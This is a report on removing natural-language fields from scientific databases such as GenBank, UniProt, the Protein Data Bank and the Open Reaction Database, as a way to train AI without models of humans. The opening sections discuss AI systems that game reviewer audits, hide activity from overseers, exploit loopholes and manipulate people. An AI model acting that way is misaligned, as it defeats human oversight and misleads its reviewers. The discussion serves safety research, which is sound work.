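# Removing natural language from structured scientific records, and what remains

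## Why remove language from scientific records

Scientific databases hold both measurements and words. The entry for a stretch of DNA gives the order of its chemical letters, along with the name of the organism, the titles of papers about it and any remarks from the submitting scientist. Removing the language means deleting or recoding the words and keeping everything else. The question comes up in AI safety because some researchers want AI systems that are good at science and know very little about people. Such a system needs training data with little information about people, and databases of sequences, molecules and reactions are an obvious source.

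### What a record holds

GenBank is the public DNA database of the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) in the United States. One of its entries covers 5,028 letters of DNA from baker's yeast, and NCBI's *Sample GenBank Record* reproduces it with comments on the fields. A few of them look like this:

| Field | Value | Kind of value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence | gatcctccat atacaacggt … | measurement |
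| Accession number | U49845 | opaque identifier |
| Division | PLN | closed vocabulary |
| Organism | Saccharomyces cerevisiae | name |
| Gene | AXL2 | lexicalised identifier |
| Function | required for axial budding pattern of S. cerevisiae | free text |
| Title of a cited paper | Selection of axial growth sites in yeast … | free text |

An entry of this kind is a *record*, and it consists of named *fields* with values. The *schema* is the published definition of which fields a record may have and what kind of value each one takes. For the annotations in GenBank and its European and Japanese partner databases, the schema is *The DDBJ/ENA/GenBank Feature Table Definition* (2026) from their collaboration, INSDC. *Free text* is a value that the person filling in the field may word as they like. A *closed vocabulary* is a fixed list from which the value must come. For example, GenBank has 18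 division codes, including PLN for plants, fungi and algae.

An *identifier* is a code that picks out one thing. U49845 is *opaque* because its spelling doesn't reveal that the record is about yeast. AXL2 is *lexicalised* because anyone who knows that the gene affects axial budding can see "axial" in it.

*Field-level stripping* means identifying the free-text fields in the schema and deleting them from every record without reading their values. In the yeast record, this would remove the function and the paper title. It would leave AXL2, the Latin species name and the PLN code, all of which people made from words. What remains is the *language residue*.

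### The argument for AI without human models

A *human model* is an AI system's internal knowledge of how people think, judge and behave. Much safety research tries to build one. What people want is hard to write down, so researchers train systems on human approval, stated preferences or observed behaviour and let the system infer the rest. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) gave several reasons to be wary of human models and asked their colleagues to put more effort into approaches that avoid them.

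Their first reason concerns audits. Suppose an AI system has designed a mass transit network for a city. Engineers test the system on made-up cities, read its designs and supporting arguments, and find them convincing. Kumar and Garrabrant say that how much this should reassure the engineers depends on what the system knows. If it knows about transit and nothing about reviewers, a design that looks good is probably good. But if it also knows in detail what reviewers approve of, the design may look good for that reason alone.

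Bayes' rule makes the point exact. The odds that a design is good, once it has passed review, are:

odds(good, given a pass) = [P(pass if good) ÷ P(pass if bad)] × odds(good before review)

As a hypothetical example, if reviewers pass 95% of good designs and 5% of bad ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a design is good by 19. If the system then learns what reviewers like, so that 80% of its bad designs get through, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.2. The review is then nearly worthless, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem as mutual information (a measure of how much one thing reveals about another) between the system's outputs and the human judgement that checks them.

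Even without human models, engineers who keep rejecting bad designs and debugging the system will tend, over many rounds, to end up with a version whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts only once per round of debugging and not throughout the system's own optimisation.

The second reason is that bugs may make the first very capable system differ from its design. A program that pursues the opposite of human preferences because of a sign error would be even worse than one that accidentally pursues puzzle-solving without limit, and that error is possible only if the system encodes human preferences. A good psychological model makes it much easier for a system to hide activity from its overseers, find loopholes they will miss and change their minds. If a system accurately encodes what people value, outsiders can also try to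 coerce it by threatening those things.

Garrabrant later moved to a different main reason. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation between him and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Garrabrant argued that, with enough work, overseers might learn to tell from a system's internals whether it is reasoning about physics or about people. He thought it close to hopeless to tell whether a system is modelling people honestly or in order to manipulate them. A flat ban on modelling people would therefore be the easier rule to enforce.

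These arguments differ in how thoroughly language must be removed from the data. Audits gradually get worse as the system learns more about its auditors, so a little leftover language does a little harm. The oversight argument depends on a clear distinction between thinking about people and not thinking about them, which a system with a faint, scattered human model would blur. Kumar and Garrabrant leaned towards the stricter standard in 2019, writing that if human modelling is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all.

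### Objections, including their own

Kumar and Garrabrant did not think this would be easy. Under the heading "Implicit Human Models", they warned that even tasks that seem unrelated to people contain a little information about the people who set them. A transit network is for human passengers, so the task contains information about them. An abstract puzzle contains information about its designer. The same objection applies to a scientific database, probably more strongly than to a puzzle. Someone sequenced that piece of yeast DNA because they had a question about budding, then chose which features to annotate and which words to use. The choices of sequence and features still shape the record after the words are deleted.

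They also admitted that it is unclear how to use such a system, even if it can prove theorems or design molecules. Somebody still has to turn what people want into a problem that doesn't mention people, and nobody knows how to automate that step without modelling people.

Shah objected most strongly on performance, arguing that users want only a tiny fraction of what an AI system could do. Each bit of information about their wishes halves the space of possibilities, so the most useful systems will be those that take in the most bits. But a system with that much information understands people very well, which is what the proposal set out to avoid. A developer who withholds the information gets a less useful product, which is viable only if competitors can be kept from building the better one or if the developer is far enough ahead not to care.

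The other half of Shah's reply is about oversight, in which people can grade only a system's answers or also grade how it reached them. Grading the process could make a system much safer, but it also gives the system a lot of information about human judgement during training. A strict rule against human models therefore rules out one of the better tools for catching bad reasoning. Shah initially thought that a system's task mostly determines how much it learns about people, but came to accept that feedback on process adds a good deal even when the task is physics.

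Shah also doubted that the protection would last. A system somewhat smarter than people and trained only on science would have trouble deceiving anyone, but a far smarter one, if it had goals and wanted resources, could study people on its own initiative.

Shah and Garrabrant disagreed less than this suggests. Shah agreed that steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing is worthwhile, and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, as proof that AI can do some superhuman science without learning from human reasoning. But Shah expected general scientific reasoning to be far harder to learn from scratch than from people. Garrabrant thought there was only a small chance that such systems would be enough to get the world through safely, but that this chance justified the work. The case for training without human models seems sound for narrow tools,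 but no one has given a good answer to Shah's objection for anything like a general artificial scientist.

### From the argument to the databases

If the concern is that an AI will develop models of humans, human writing is the first thing to remove from its training data. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop such models than one trained on human text and video. Scientific measurements fall between these two kinds of data, because people choose what to measure but don't determine the results, such as the order of the letters in a yeast sequence. A developer who accepts the argument above and wants a system that is useful in chemistry or biology would therefore restrict training to something like scientific data.

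Scientific databases are full of prose. According to INSDC, most values in the descriptive fields attached to a sequence feature are text phrases. NCBI warns people searching GenBank that definition lines follow no controlled vocabulary and that authors determine the content of their records. The yeast record also names a submitter and the university where that person worked. The instruction "train only on scientific databases" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which parts of each record count as data. Whether a rule can make that distinction is a question for later.

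### Models that have read prose, and models that have not

What stripping achieves depends heavily on what the model has read before.

A model that already reads prose, such as any general-purpose chatbot, can use a name to recall what it has learned elsewhere. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents multiple-choice questions about single-cell datasets, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. In one run, the agent had to choose the gene that identifies endothelial cells, but Zhang and Li had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the files. The agent reported that PECAM1 was missing and still chose it as the answer.

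They then took ten questions that involved named genes and replaced the gene names with opaque identifiers throughout. Without seeing any data, agents running Anthropic's Claude models answered 87% correctly before the change and 27%, close to chance, after it. With the data, their accuracy fell only slightly, from 94% to 91%. So the agents had been using the names to get answers that they could also have got from the measurements. One question stayed easy without data because the models recognised the study from its background description. This is an example of *relinking*, which means working out which named thing an opaque identifier stands for.

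A model like this has already learned human models from prose, so stripping language from the records does not remove them. Stripping the records can still affect whether the model's conclusions rest on the data it is given or on literature from its training. That matters to anyone checking its science, but it is a much smaller benefit than the one Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind.

A model trained from scratch on stripped records alone has no sentence connecting AXL2 with budding in its training data. It does have the name's spelling, which resembles that of another yeast gene, AXL1, and the information that appears with the name in the record, such as a protein sequence, a species and the neighbouring gene REV7. Both can be informative. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports tests of Ember-V1, a text model, on cells written as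 lists of gene names. Ablating the names to remove their meaning caused only a moderate drop in performance, which suggests that much of the signal lay in the order of the lists and their similarity to one another. Ember-V1 had been trained on prose, though, so this is indirect evidence about a model trained only on stripped records.

The nearest experiment with training from scratch, reported in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026), removed names and kept the prose. It replaced the names of people, places and organisations in news stories and Wikipedia articles with placeholders such as PERSON184. The resulting models did little better than chance on factual questions when they had no source text to consult. This happened even though the software missed 10–13% of the names and some descriptions still identified a person (a 44th president born on an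 island, for instance), so cutting the link between names and facts during training evidently works even when the cut is incomplete. The models still learned plenty about people in general, because all their training text was written by humans.

For a model that has never read prose, the safety argument depends on whether it forms a model of humans at all. A list of gene symbols seems unlikely to teach it to flatter a reviewer. Later contact with language seems a more realistic worry. If someone then trains the model on text, or connects it to a chatbot so that scientists can ask it questions in English, every name left in the records links what it has learned to the published literature. Opaque identifiers would at least have to be relinked first. Without any connection to language, somebody has to translate each question into database fields and each answer back into English, which makes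 the model less useful in practice.

### Whether anyone has done it

There is no public record of anyone training a system on stripped scientific records to keep it free of human models. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant described engineering work on safe AI without human models as neglected, and this version of the idea still is. Related projects had other aims: AlphaFold's developers wanted to predict protein structures, Cohen and colleagues wanted language models that rely on the evidence they are given, and Zhang and Li wanted a fairer test of AI scientists.

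Developers filter training data for safety, but they target other kinds of content. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends curating training data to limit dual-use knowledge, such as how to mount a cyber or biological attack.

The best-known proposal for a safer scientific AI keeps human writing in its training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. The paper mentions limiting an AI's knowledge to one domain as one way to reduce risk, but Scientist AI is meant to serve as a check on other AIs, so it must be able to explain human behaviour and predict what deceptive agents will do. The human text it trains on is marked with its context, as *AI Safety* (2026) describes, so that the system can take account of what people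 claim and want without treating the claims as facts or adopting the goals.

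## How field-level removal works on sequence records

Field-level removal takes very little code. Most mistakes come from relying on the schemas, which were designed to help biologists exchange annotations and so don't mark which values are natural language.

### The procedure

For each record, the program:

1. parses the record into fields and values;
2. looks up the declared format of each field in the schema;
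3. keeps the value, drops the field, recodes the value (replaces it with a code) or shortens it;
4. validates what is left.

GenBank and its partners distribute records as text files in which long values run over several lines, so a simple filter can miss part of a value. They call the descriptive fields *qualifiers* and write them with a leading slash. In one of INSDC's examples, the /function of a rat gene is "Dual specificity protein tyrosine/threonine kinase", with a line break before "kinase". A filter that deletes only the line starting with /function leaves "kinase" in the record. One that treats every slash as the start of a new qualifier may leave "threonine kinase".

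Recoding has to be consistent, so that two records from the same organism still share a code. With free text, consistency depends on spelling, because a program that doesn't interpret values will give "leaf" and "leaves" unrelated codes. Someone then has to merge the codes by hand or accept the noise.

Shortening suits values that begin with a standard term. For example, /geo_loc_name holds a country or sea from a fixed list, optionally followed by a region and locality in the submitter's own words. Cutting "France:Cote d'Azur, Antibes" at the colon leaves only "France".

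In the last step, the program checks that no unlisted fields remain and that every remaining value has the expected format. A stripped record breaks the official INSDC rule that every record must name its organism in /organism, so the developer needs either a modified schema or a dummy organism.

### The declared formats

INSDC describes four formats for the value of a qualifier:

- Free text is any string of printable characters in double quotation marks.
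- A controlled vocabulary is a closed vocabulary under another name. The direction in which DNA replicates, for instance, must be left, right or both.
- A citation number, in square brackets, points to an entry in the record's own list of references.
- A sequence is a run of DNA letters written out inside a location.

Two of the four are almost out of use. INSDC banned written-out sequences in locations in December 1998 and closed the /citation qualifier to new entries in May 2021. That leaves free text or a fixed list for new records.

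The full list of qualifiers in version 11.4 of the schema, from April 2026, has 105 entries. Of these, 52 have the format "text", or 54 counting the two gene tags that must be a single unbroken token. Another 12 are flags such as /transgenic, which have no value. The rest take a choice from a list, a number, a position or a structured string with slots, some of which accept free text. Eight of the 52 text qualifiers are now closed to new entries but remain on older records, so a stripping program still has to handle them.

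A rule that drops every qualifier whose value is declared as "text" would remove about half of the qualifiers. INSDC defines "text" as "any text or character string", so the rule would delete species names and map coordinates along with prose, such as a remark about a dirty sample. The INSDC schema has no marker for natural language, although ST.26, the standard for sequences in patents, does.

### White clover, before and after

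One of INSDC's format examples, identical in versions 11.3 (October 2024) and 11.4, is a gene from *Trifolium repens* (white clover). The table shows the original record, the result of dropping every qualifier declared as "text", and the result of using a hand-checked list. The codes in the last column are invented, and a dash marks a dropped field.

| Field | Original value | Declared format | After dropping "text" | After a reviewed list |
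| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| source (position) | 1..1859 | position | 1..1859 | 1..1859 |
| /db_xref | taxon:3899 | database and identifier | taxon:3899 | G1 |
| /organism | Trifolium repens | "text" | – | – |
| /tissue_type | leaves | "text" | – | T1 |
| /clone | TRE361 | "text" | – | – |
| /mol_type | genomic DNA | fixed list | genomic DNA | M1 |
| CDS (position of the coding sequence) | 14..1495 | position | 14..1495 | 14..1495 |
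| /db_xref | MENDEL:11000 | database and identifier | MENDEL:11000 | – |
| /db_xref | UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot:P26204 | database and identifier | UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot:P26204 | – |
| /note | non-cyanogenic | "text" | – | – |
| /EC_number | 3.2.1.21 | "text" | – | 3.2.1.21 |
| /product | beta-glucosidase | "text" | – | – |
| /protein_id | CAA40058.1 | identifier | CAA40058.1 | P1 |
| /translation | MDFIVAIFALF … | amino acid letters | MDFIVAIFALF … | MDFIVAIFALF … |

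Dropping "text" qualifiers removes six of the twelve. Five are names or words, and the sixth is the EC number, a four-part code that classifies an enzyme by the reaction it speeds up. The code 3.2.1.21 stands for beta-glucosidases, so it carries the same information as the product name without the English. This crude rule deletes both, so a model would have to infer the enzyme's function from its sequence.

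The crude rule also keeps four identifiers that anyone can look up. One of them, P26204, is an accession number in UniProt, the main public database of proteins, and looking it up reveals the names that the program removed. The reviewed list drops or recodes these identifiers.

In version 11.3, INSDC's entry for coding sequences gives the format of /translation, which holds the protein sequence, as "text". The qualifier list in version 11.4 gives it as one-letter amino acid abbreviations. A program that took its formats from the coding-sequence entry would delete the most useful value in the record. This mistake is easy to undo, because the databases generate the translation automatically from the DNA. It is also easy to catch. Positions 14 to 1495 cover 1,482 letters, or 494 groups of three. The last group is the stop signal, so the protein should have 493 amino acids, which a validator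 can check without any natural language.

Removing the note "non-cyanogenic" loses that information permanently. White clover leaves can release hydrogen cyanide when an animal chews them, and a beta-glucosidase carries out one of the steps. The note identified the enzyme in this record as a different beta-glucosidase. Both enzymes have the same EC number, so only the note recorded the difference. The protein sequence presumably determines the difference, but nothing in the stripped record indicates which part of the sequence to look at.

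### Where format and content part

The EC number isn't a one-off. These examples all come from INSDC's own list of qualifiers:

| Qualifier | Declared format | Example | What the value is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| /altitude | "text" | 330.12 m | a measurement |
| /lat_lon | "text" | 47.94 N 28.12 W | a measurement |
| /rpt_unit_seq | "text" | aagggc | a DNA sequence |
| /cultivar | "text" | Candy Cane | the name of a plant variety |
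| /collected_by | "text" | Dan Janzen | a person's name |
| /host | "text" | Homo sapiens 12 year old girl | a species and a description of a patient |
| /specimen_voucher | structured string | personal:Dan Janzen:99-SRNP-2003 | a code with a person's name inside |
| /exception | fixed list | reasons given in citation | a pointer to prose |

So filtering fields by their declared format wrongly removes measurements, and it misses a person's name because the name fills a slot in a structured code.

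Pattern matching can preserve the measurements. INSDC gives the exact layout of a latitude and longitude in a comment, down to the number of decimal places, and a program can keep the field only when the value fits. The program has to inspect the characters but not interpret them. The pattern for EC numbers has to allow for a dash or an "n1" where the classification is unfinished. Frequencies are harder to match because their format varies. INSDC's examples of how often a variant occurs in a population are "23/108", "1 in 12" and ".85", so any pattern strict enough to exclude language would probably lose some real data.

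Names in structured fields have to be assessed slot by slot. In /specimen_voucher, the first slot is normally the code of a museum or herbarium, but specimens often stay in private collections for years. It is safest to keep the field only when the first slot matches a listed institution, though even then the specimen number may follow a collector's own system.

Blanking a value is not always as safe as dropping the field. The /replace qualifier gives the letters a variant has in place of the ones shown, so /replace="a" means the variant has an "a" there. An empty /replace means the variant lacks those letters. A program that blanked all text values would turn every substitution in the database into a deletion, and the output would still pass any format check.

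### Keep-lists and drop-lists

A developer can list the fields to keep and drop everything else, or list the fields to drop and keep everything else. The two methods can give identical output when the list is written, but if the schema later gains a field, the first method drops it and the second keeps it.

In June 2024, INSDC began replacing the qualifier /country with /geo_loc_name. A drop-list written in 2023 that included /country would let place names in new records through under the new label, without any warning. A keep-list from 2023 that allowed /country would silently remove the location from new records while keeping it in old ones, and a model might learn to associate recent samples with missing locations.

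The keep-list is clearly better for keeping language out, because when it fails, it loses data rather than letting words through. Its weakness is that nobody notices the missing data. The obvious fix is to stop the program whenever it reaches an unlisted field and have a person decide whether to keep the field.

That person will have to update the rules regularly. *Feature Table Definition revised* (2026), a notice from DDBJ, the Japanese partner database, announced version 11.4 on 10 May 2026, about a year and a half after the date on version 11.3. Several fixed lists, including the classes of regulatory DNA, are complete only on separate web pages, which can change between editions. The published text of version 11.4 also contains a drafting note, set off by rows of hash signs, that proposes moving another list to the web. A program can't reliably read its rules from a document like this,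 so someone has to transcribe them and record which version they came from.

### GenBank headers and UniProt lines

A GenBank record also contains natural language in the header above its qualifiers. In INSDC's sample entry for a gene from the bacterium *Listeria ivanovii*, the name of the gene's product, superoxide dismutase, appears in the /product qualifier and in three header fields: the definition line, the keywords and the title of a cited paper. Removing /product alone would leave the name in the three header fields.

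Most header lines are easy to classify. The program removes the definition, keywords, authors and titles. It can keep the accession number or replace it with a new code, and it keeps the sequence at the bottom. LOCUS and JOURNAL are harder. LOCUS puts a short name, the sequence length, the molecule type, the division and a date on one line, so the program has to split the line and remove only the name. In the sample entry the name is LISOD, which evidently combines *Listeria ivanovii* with *sod*, the gene's symbol. JOURNAL should contain a journal reference, but one of the sample entry's two JOURNAL lines holds the submitter's postal address in Würzburg.

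The European version of the same record starts each line with a two-letter code, such as DE for the description and RT for the title of a reference. UniProt's text format does the same. A first pass over a UniProt record could keep AC (accession numbers), OX (the organism's taxonomy number), PE (a five-point rating of the evidence that the protein exists) and SQ (the sequence). It would drop DE (protein names), GN (gene names), OS (the species) and the reference lines, whose codes start with R.

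UniProt's CC (comment) lines are the difficult case. Curators use them to summarize what the literature has established about a protein, and the procedure should remove that prose. But the comments fall under fixed headings, and some of these hold data. The catalytic activity heading includes reaction identifiers and an EC number, and the biophysical properties heading includes measured reaction constants. Dropping all CC lines would discard these laboratory measurements, so a good list has to specify headings and the parts within them. The FT lines, which mark positions along the protein, present a similar but smaller problem because they combine numeric positions with free text in the /note field.

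### The science that goes with the text

Some of the information the program deletes remains elsewhere in the record. The taxonomy number stands in for the species name, and the EC number stands in for the product name if the protein is an enzyme. Coordinates give part of what a submitter might have written about the sampling site.

Other facts exist only as text. INSDC's example for /phenotype is "erythromycin resistance", meaning that the gene lets a bacterium survive that antibiotic. Its example for /isolation_source is "permanent Antarctic sea ice". The /experiment qualifier records which laboratory method supports an annotation. If the program deletes this text without keeping the optional category at its start, a model can no longer distinguish a measured feature from a guess. INSDC asks submitters to fill in /function only where the gene and product names don't already convey the function,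 so the field tends to appear on the genes whose function is least obvious.

The loss is greatest for new discoveries. Several fixed lists include an "other" entry for things that don't fit yet. A scientist who finds a new class of regulatory DNA enters "other" and explains the class in /note. The same goes for a new kind of recombination site or a chemically modified DNA letter that isn't on the list. Once the program has dropped the notes, all of these look alike. A model trained on the result could learn the established categories well but couldn't distinguish between things outside them, which is a poor fit for a system meant to make discoveries.

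A developer could try to preserve such facts by cleaning the notes instead of dropping them. Hospitals have tried something similar, and there are good measurements of the results.

### The precedent from medical images

Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM. A DICOM file holds the image and a header of numbered fields, including the patient's name, the date of the scan and comments by staff. Before publishing scans for research, a hospital has to remove whatever identifies the patient. *DICOM PS3.15 2026b* (2026), from NEMA, the American manufacturers' association that publishes the standard, lists hundreds of fields in a table and assigns an action to each.

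The actions are similar to the ones above: keep the field, remove it, empty it, replace its value with a dummy, or replace an identifier consistently across a set of files. The choice between removing, emptying and inserting a dummy often depends on whether the format requires the field, so the mandatory /organism can be given a dummy value. Another action, "clean", replaces a value with one of similar meaning that doesn't identify anybody. Cleaning isn't field-level stripping, because a person or program has to read the value.

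NEMA lets developers choose between a keep-list and a drop-list. It warns that a drop-list may fail when the standard grows or a manufacturer adds its own fields, and that a keep-list needs a lot of checking to avoid discarding useful data. *Transforming a clinical study database into a structured database* describes a keep-list of the fields needed to display and measure the images, plus a few, such as the scanner's manufacturer, to control for bias. *On the construction of a large-scale database* describes a drop-list used on lung scans from the Ottawa Hospital. A script removed the fields known to identify patients and then all manufacturers' private fields, and the developers checked at least one case from each type of camera for anything left over. An image-processing tool described in *QICOM* (2026) stops before writing any output if it meets a file it can't de-identify.

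These tools have a mixed record. *A Hybrid AI-based and Rule-based Approach to DICOM De-identification* (Haghiri, 2025) describes an earlier test of ten free programs. Only five could fully de-identify the required fields, and four of those needed careful customisation to do it. The best recent evidence comes from a competition described in *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025). The organisers planted made-up names, dates and numbers in real scans that were already anonymous, then asked ten teams to remove the planted details and keep everything useful. The final test covered 29,660 images from 322 patients.

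The overall scores look superb, from 97.91% to 99.93% of actions correct. But removing planted details from text made up only 5,816 of the 581,265 actions, or 1%, and the teams did much worse on those:

| Team | Overall score | Failed to remove identifying text | Wrongly removed other text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest overall score | 99.93% | 142 (2.4%) | 196 (0.08%) |
| Jiang and colleagues | 99.92% | 326 (5.6%) | 131 (0.05%) |
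| Haghiri | 99.91% | 103 (1.8%) | 310 (0.12%) |
| Most text left in | 99.68% | 1,338 (23.0%) | 310 (0.12%) |
| Lowest overall score | 97.91% | 245 (4.2%) | 3,587 (1.4%) |

*A DICOM Image De-identification Algorithm in the MIDI-B Challenge* (Jiang, Xie and Wan, 2025) describes the runner-up, which got all but 487 actions right. Two thirds of its errors were failures to remove text. Haghiri's team, which left the least text behind, combined its rules with RoBERTa, a language model. In one failure from the competition, cleaning removed the word "MASS" from a field describing a routine breast scan for a mass but kept the planted patient number at the end of the field.

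Mechanical replacement went far better. Four teams replaced all 40,633 identifiers without an error. Teams made between 1 and 18 errors in the 2,306 dates. Pei and colleagues suggest that inconsistent formats and free text in some of the date values caused these errors. Sequence databases have the same mismatch between format and content.

The leak rates of 1.8% to 23% don't apply directly to field-level removal. They arose largely because the competition required teams to keep the useful words in free-text fields. A program that deleted those fields whole would have failed that requirement, but it would have left far fewer of the planted details. The rates are a better guide to what would happen if a developer tried to clean the notes in GenBank instead of deleting them, though even there they are probably too low. The teams had a month to tune their programs on similar data, and they were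 looking for names, dates and patient numbers, which look different from the text around them. Language in a note doesn't stand out in this way, because the whole note is language. For sequence records, then, the sensible choice is to drop free-text fields whole and accept the loss of facts like "non-cyanogenic".

The two tasks also have different standards of success. Clunie, Flanders and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group*, aim to reduce the risk of identifying a patient enough that a hospital can share the images publicly. A little leftover text is acceptable if it doesn't identify anyone. A similar amount is acceptable under Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits, but less is acceptable under Garrabrant's later argument about oversight. NEMA warns that following its table doesn't guarantee the removal of all identifying information.

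## Structure and reaction records

Protein structures and chemical reactions pose nearly opposite problems for field-level removal. A structure record consists mostly of numbers, and its schema is machine-readable. Many reaction records began as paragraphs of English, and some of the chemistry was never extracted into structured fields.

### The dictionary behind protein structures

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the public archive of three-dimensional structures of proteins, DNA and RNA. It grew from seven structures in 1971 to more than 188,000 by 2022 (Westbrook, Young and colleagues, *PDBx/mmCIF Ecosystem*, 2022). Each record lists named items and their values in a format called PDBx/mmCIF. The format's schema is a dictionary written in the same format. It gives every item a type and, where applicable, a closed vocabulary, a permitted range and links to other items, so a program can check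 a record against it.

The archive adopted dictionaries because definitions written in English were too imprecise for software. A Protein Data Bank (1994) newsletter gave the example of country names, where it was unclear whether "Au" and "Australia" were both acceptable and whether they meant the same thing. A dictionary can settle this by specifying which words are allowed, which makes the wording consistent but doesn't remove the words.

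The International Union of Crystallography's *Protein Data Bank exchange dictionary (pdbx)* defines each data type by the characters it permits. The table shows the most relevant types and what happens to them if a program drops every *text* and *line* item.

| Type | What it permits | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| float | a decimal number | the x coordinate of an atom | kept |
| int | a whole number | a position in the protein chain | kept |
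| code | characters without spaces | SER, for serine | kept |
| atcode | an atom name | OG, an oxygen atom in serine | kept |
| email | an email address | the address of a lead scientist | kept |
| line | one or more words on a single line | X-RAY DIFFRACTION | dropped |
| text | anything, over several lines | a description of how the crystal grew | dropped |

The patterns for *code*, *line* and *text* differ mainly in the white space they allow. A *code* may contain none, a *line* may contain spaces and tabs, and *text* may also contain line breaks. "Mouse" would therefore pass as a *code*, and a column of figures would pass as *text*. The types roughly indicate a value's length, which correlates with whether somebody wrote it as prose.

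### What remains of a structure

The crude rule works better on structure records than on sequence records. It keeps the coordinates and numerical facts about the experiment, such as the pH at which the crystal grew. AlphaFold's developers trained it mainly on sequences and coordinates of this kind, so a structure predictor would lose little useful training data.

The rule deletes the protein's sequence in one-letter codes, which has the type *text* because it runs over several lines. This is harmless because the file also lists the sequence in three-letter codes, as *Identifiers in PDB*, a guide from the archive's American partner, RCSB PDB, explains. Losing the experimental method matters more, because without it a model can't directly distinguish a structure measured in a crystal from one measured by electron microscopy. Depositors choose the method from a fixed list, but "X-RAY DIFFRACTION"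 can't be a *code* because it contains a space.

A better rule would check whether an item has a closed vocabulary before looking at its type. A program can read these vocabularies from the dictionary, whereas in the INSDC schema someone has to copy them out of a document by hand. The archive already filters its own files with a program, described by Westbrook and colleagues, that follows instructions in the dictionary to remove obsolete items and items for internal use. A developer could mark the language items in a private copy of the dictionary and remove them the same way. The official dictionary changes once or twice a month, far more often than the INSDC schema, though mostly to add terms to closed vocabularies.

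The rule also lets some identifying information through. wwPDB (2024), the international organisation that runs the archive, publishes the names and email addresses of principal investigators for entries deposited or revised since 24 September 2021. Email addresses have their own type, so a filter aimed only at *text* and *line* can miss them, and most contain a name. UniProt accession numbers also remain, and they lead back to protein names, as they did in the white clover record.

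The main scientific loss is the description of how the crystal was grown. X-ray work usually requires crystallizing the protein from a solution of salts and other additives, and depositors describe the mixture in their own words. Their spellings of ammonium sulfate include abbreviations, misspellings and a version with a zero in place of the letter O, so recoding would give one salt many codes, as with "leaf" and "leaves". This matters little for a model that predicts structures, but it would remove most of the information needed for a model meant to advise chemists on growing crystals.

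### Component codes and entry codes

A structure record lists every atom with the code of the amino acid or small molecule that contains it. The codes come from the PDB's Chemical Component Dictionary. For example, SER is serine and ATP is adenosine triphosphate.

According to wwPDB, depositors can't request component codes or the codes of whole entries, and both kinds "do not carry identifying information". That is true of a recent component code such as A1LU6, but not of SER and ATP, abbreviations biochemists use every day. Opaque codes are becoming more common because the three-character codes have run out and, as RCSB PDB announced, new components get five characters. But the old codes cover the common molecules, so they will continue to appear most often in the files.

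Atom names are less obviously derived from language. In OG, O stands for oxygen and G for gamma, the Greek letter that marks the atom's position in the side chain. A program can replace both component codes and atom names with numbers and lose little information, because each atom's element and coordinates are in separate fields. Those fields also make it easy to work out which number stands for serine.

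Entry codes have a longer history. Today's are arbitrary, but many early ones were mnemonics. Depositors could for many years request a code that abbreviated the name of their molecule, as Proteopedia's *PDB identification code* explains, and they chose codes such as 9ins for insulin. JenaLib, a structure library in Jena, lists the archive's oldest entries with their dates of deposit. The first five all fit the pattern:

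| Code | Molecule | Deposited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1sbt | subtilisin | August 1972 |
| 1mbn | myoglobin | April 1973 |
| 2dhb | (deoxy)haemoglobin | November 1973 |
| 3ldh | lactate dehydrogenase | June 1974 |
| 1lyz | lysozyme | February 1975 |

PDBe, the European partner, associates these meaningful codes with the period up to about 1990, when the archive had fewer than 1,000 entries. The practice seems to have faded gradually. A tubulin structure deposited in September 1997 has the code 1tub, while a bacteriorhodopsin structure from the month before has the code 1at9, which has no obvious link to the protein's name. Even if all 2,684 coordinate entries in the archive in July 1994 had mnemonic codes, they would make up only about 1.4% of the 2022 total.

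A spelling check would miss PDB codes that abbreviate a molecule's name, such as 1mbn for myoglobin. Proteopedia's *Entertaining PDB codes* lists codes that happen to look like English, including 1dog and 1lie, and the check would flag those instead. The longer codes that wwPDB will require from July 2027 won't help, because they contain the old ones. Under the rule in wwPDB's *PDB ID Extension FAQ*, 1mbn becomes pdb_00001mbn. The simple solution is to give every entry a random number, since no measurement depends on the entry code.

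### The Open Reaction Database

The Open Reaction Database (ORD) is a public repository of more than two million chemical reactions, many of them from US patents, according to *The Catechol Benchmark* (2025). It usually represents molecules as SMILES strings, which are lines of element symbols that leave out most of the hydrogens. The solvent THF, for example, is written C1CCCO1, which lists four carbons and an oxygen, with the two 1s marking the atoms that join to close a ring. A whole reaction can also be written as one string, with ">" signs separating what goes in from what comes out.

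The schema has separate parts for the inputs, the conditions, the workup (the steps that isolate the product afterwards) and the outcomes. Free text turns up in nearly all of them:

- the notes, which include safety remarks and an account of the procedure;
- the observations, which are timestamped remarks or images;
- a "details" field in many parts of the schema, for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere;
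- the supplier of each chemical, with catalogue and batch numbers in the supplier's own style.

Chemical names need more care because ORD puts names and structures in the same field. Coley (2021), a chemist who helped design the database, showed sample code in which the solvent appears twice, once with the value "THF" and the type NAME, and once with the value "C1CCCO1" and the type SMILES. A program has to check each value's type to remove the names and keep the structures, since dropping all strings would delete the structures too, and keeping the whole field would leave the names in.

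The program should then check that the value is a valid SMILES string, in case someone entered a name under the wrong type. This check can still miss errors. For example, "CO" is valid SMILES for methanol, but a chemist who typed it may have meant carbon monoxide.

Coley's slides also contain an input labelled "alcohol in THF". That phrase is the input's key in the record, where a field name would normally be, so a program that filters only values would leave it in.

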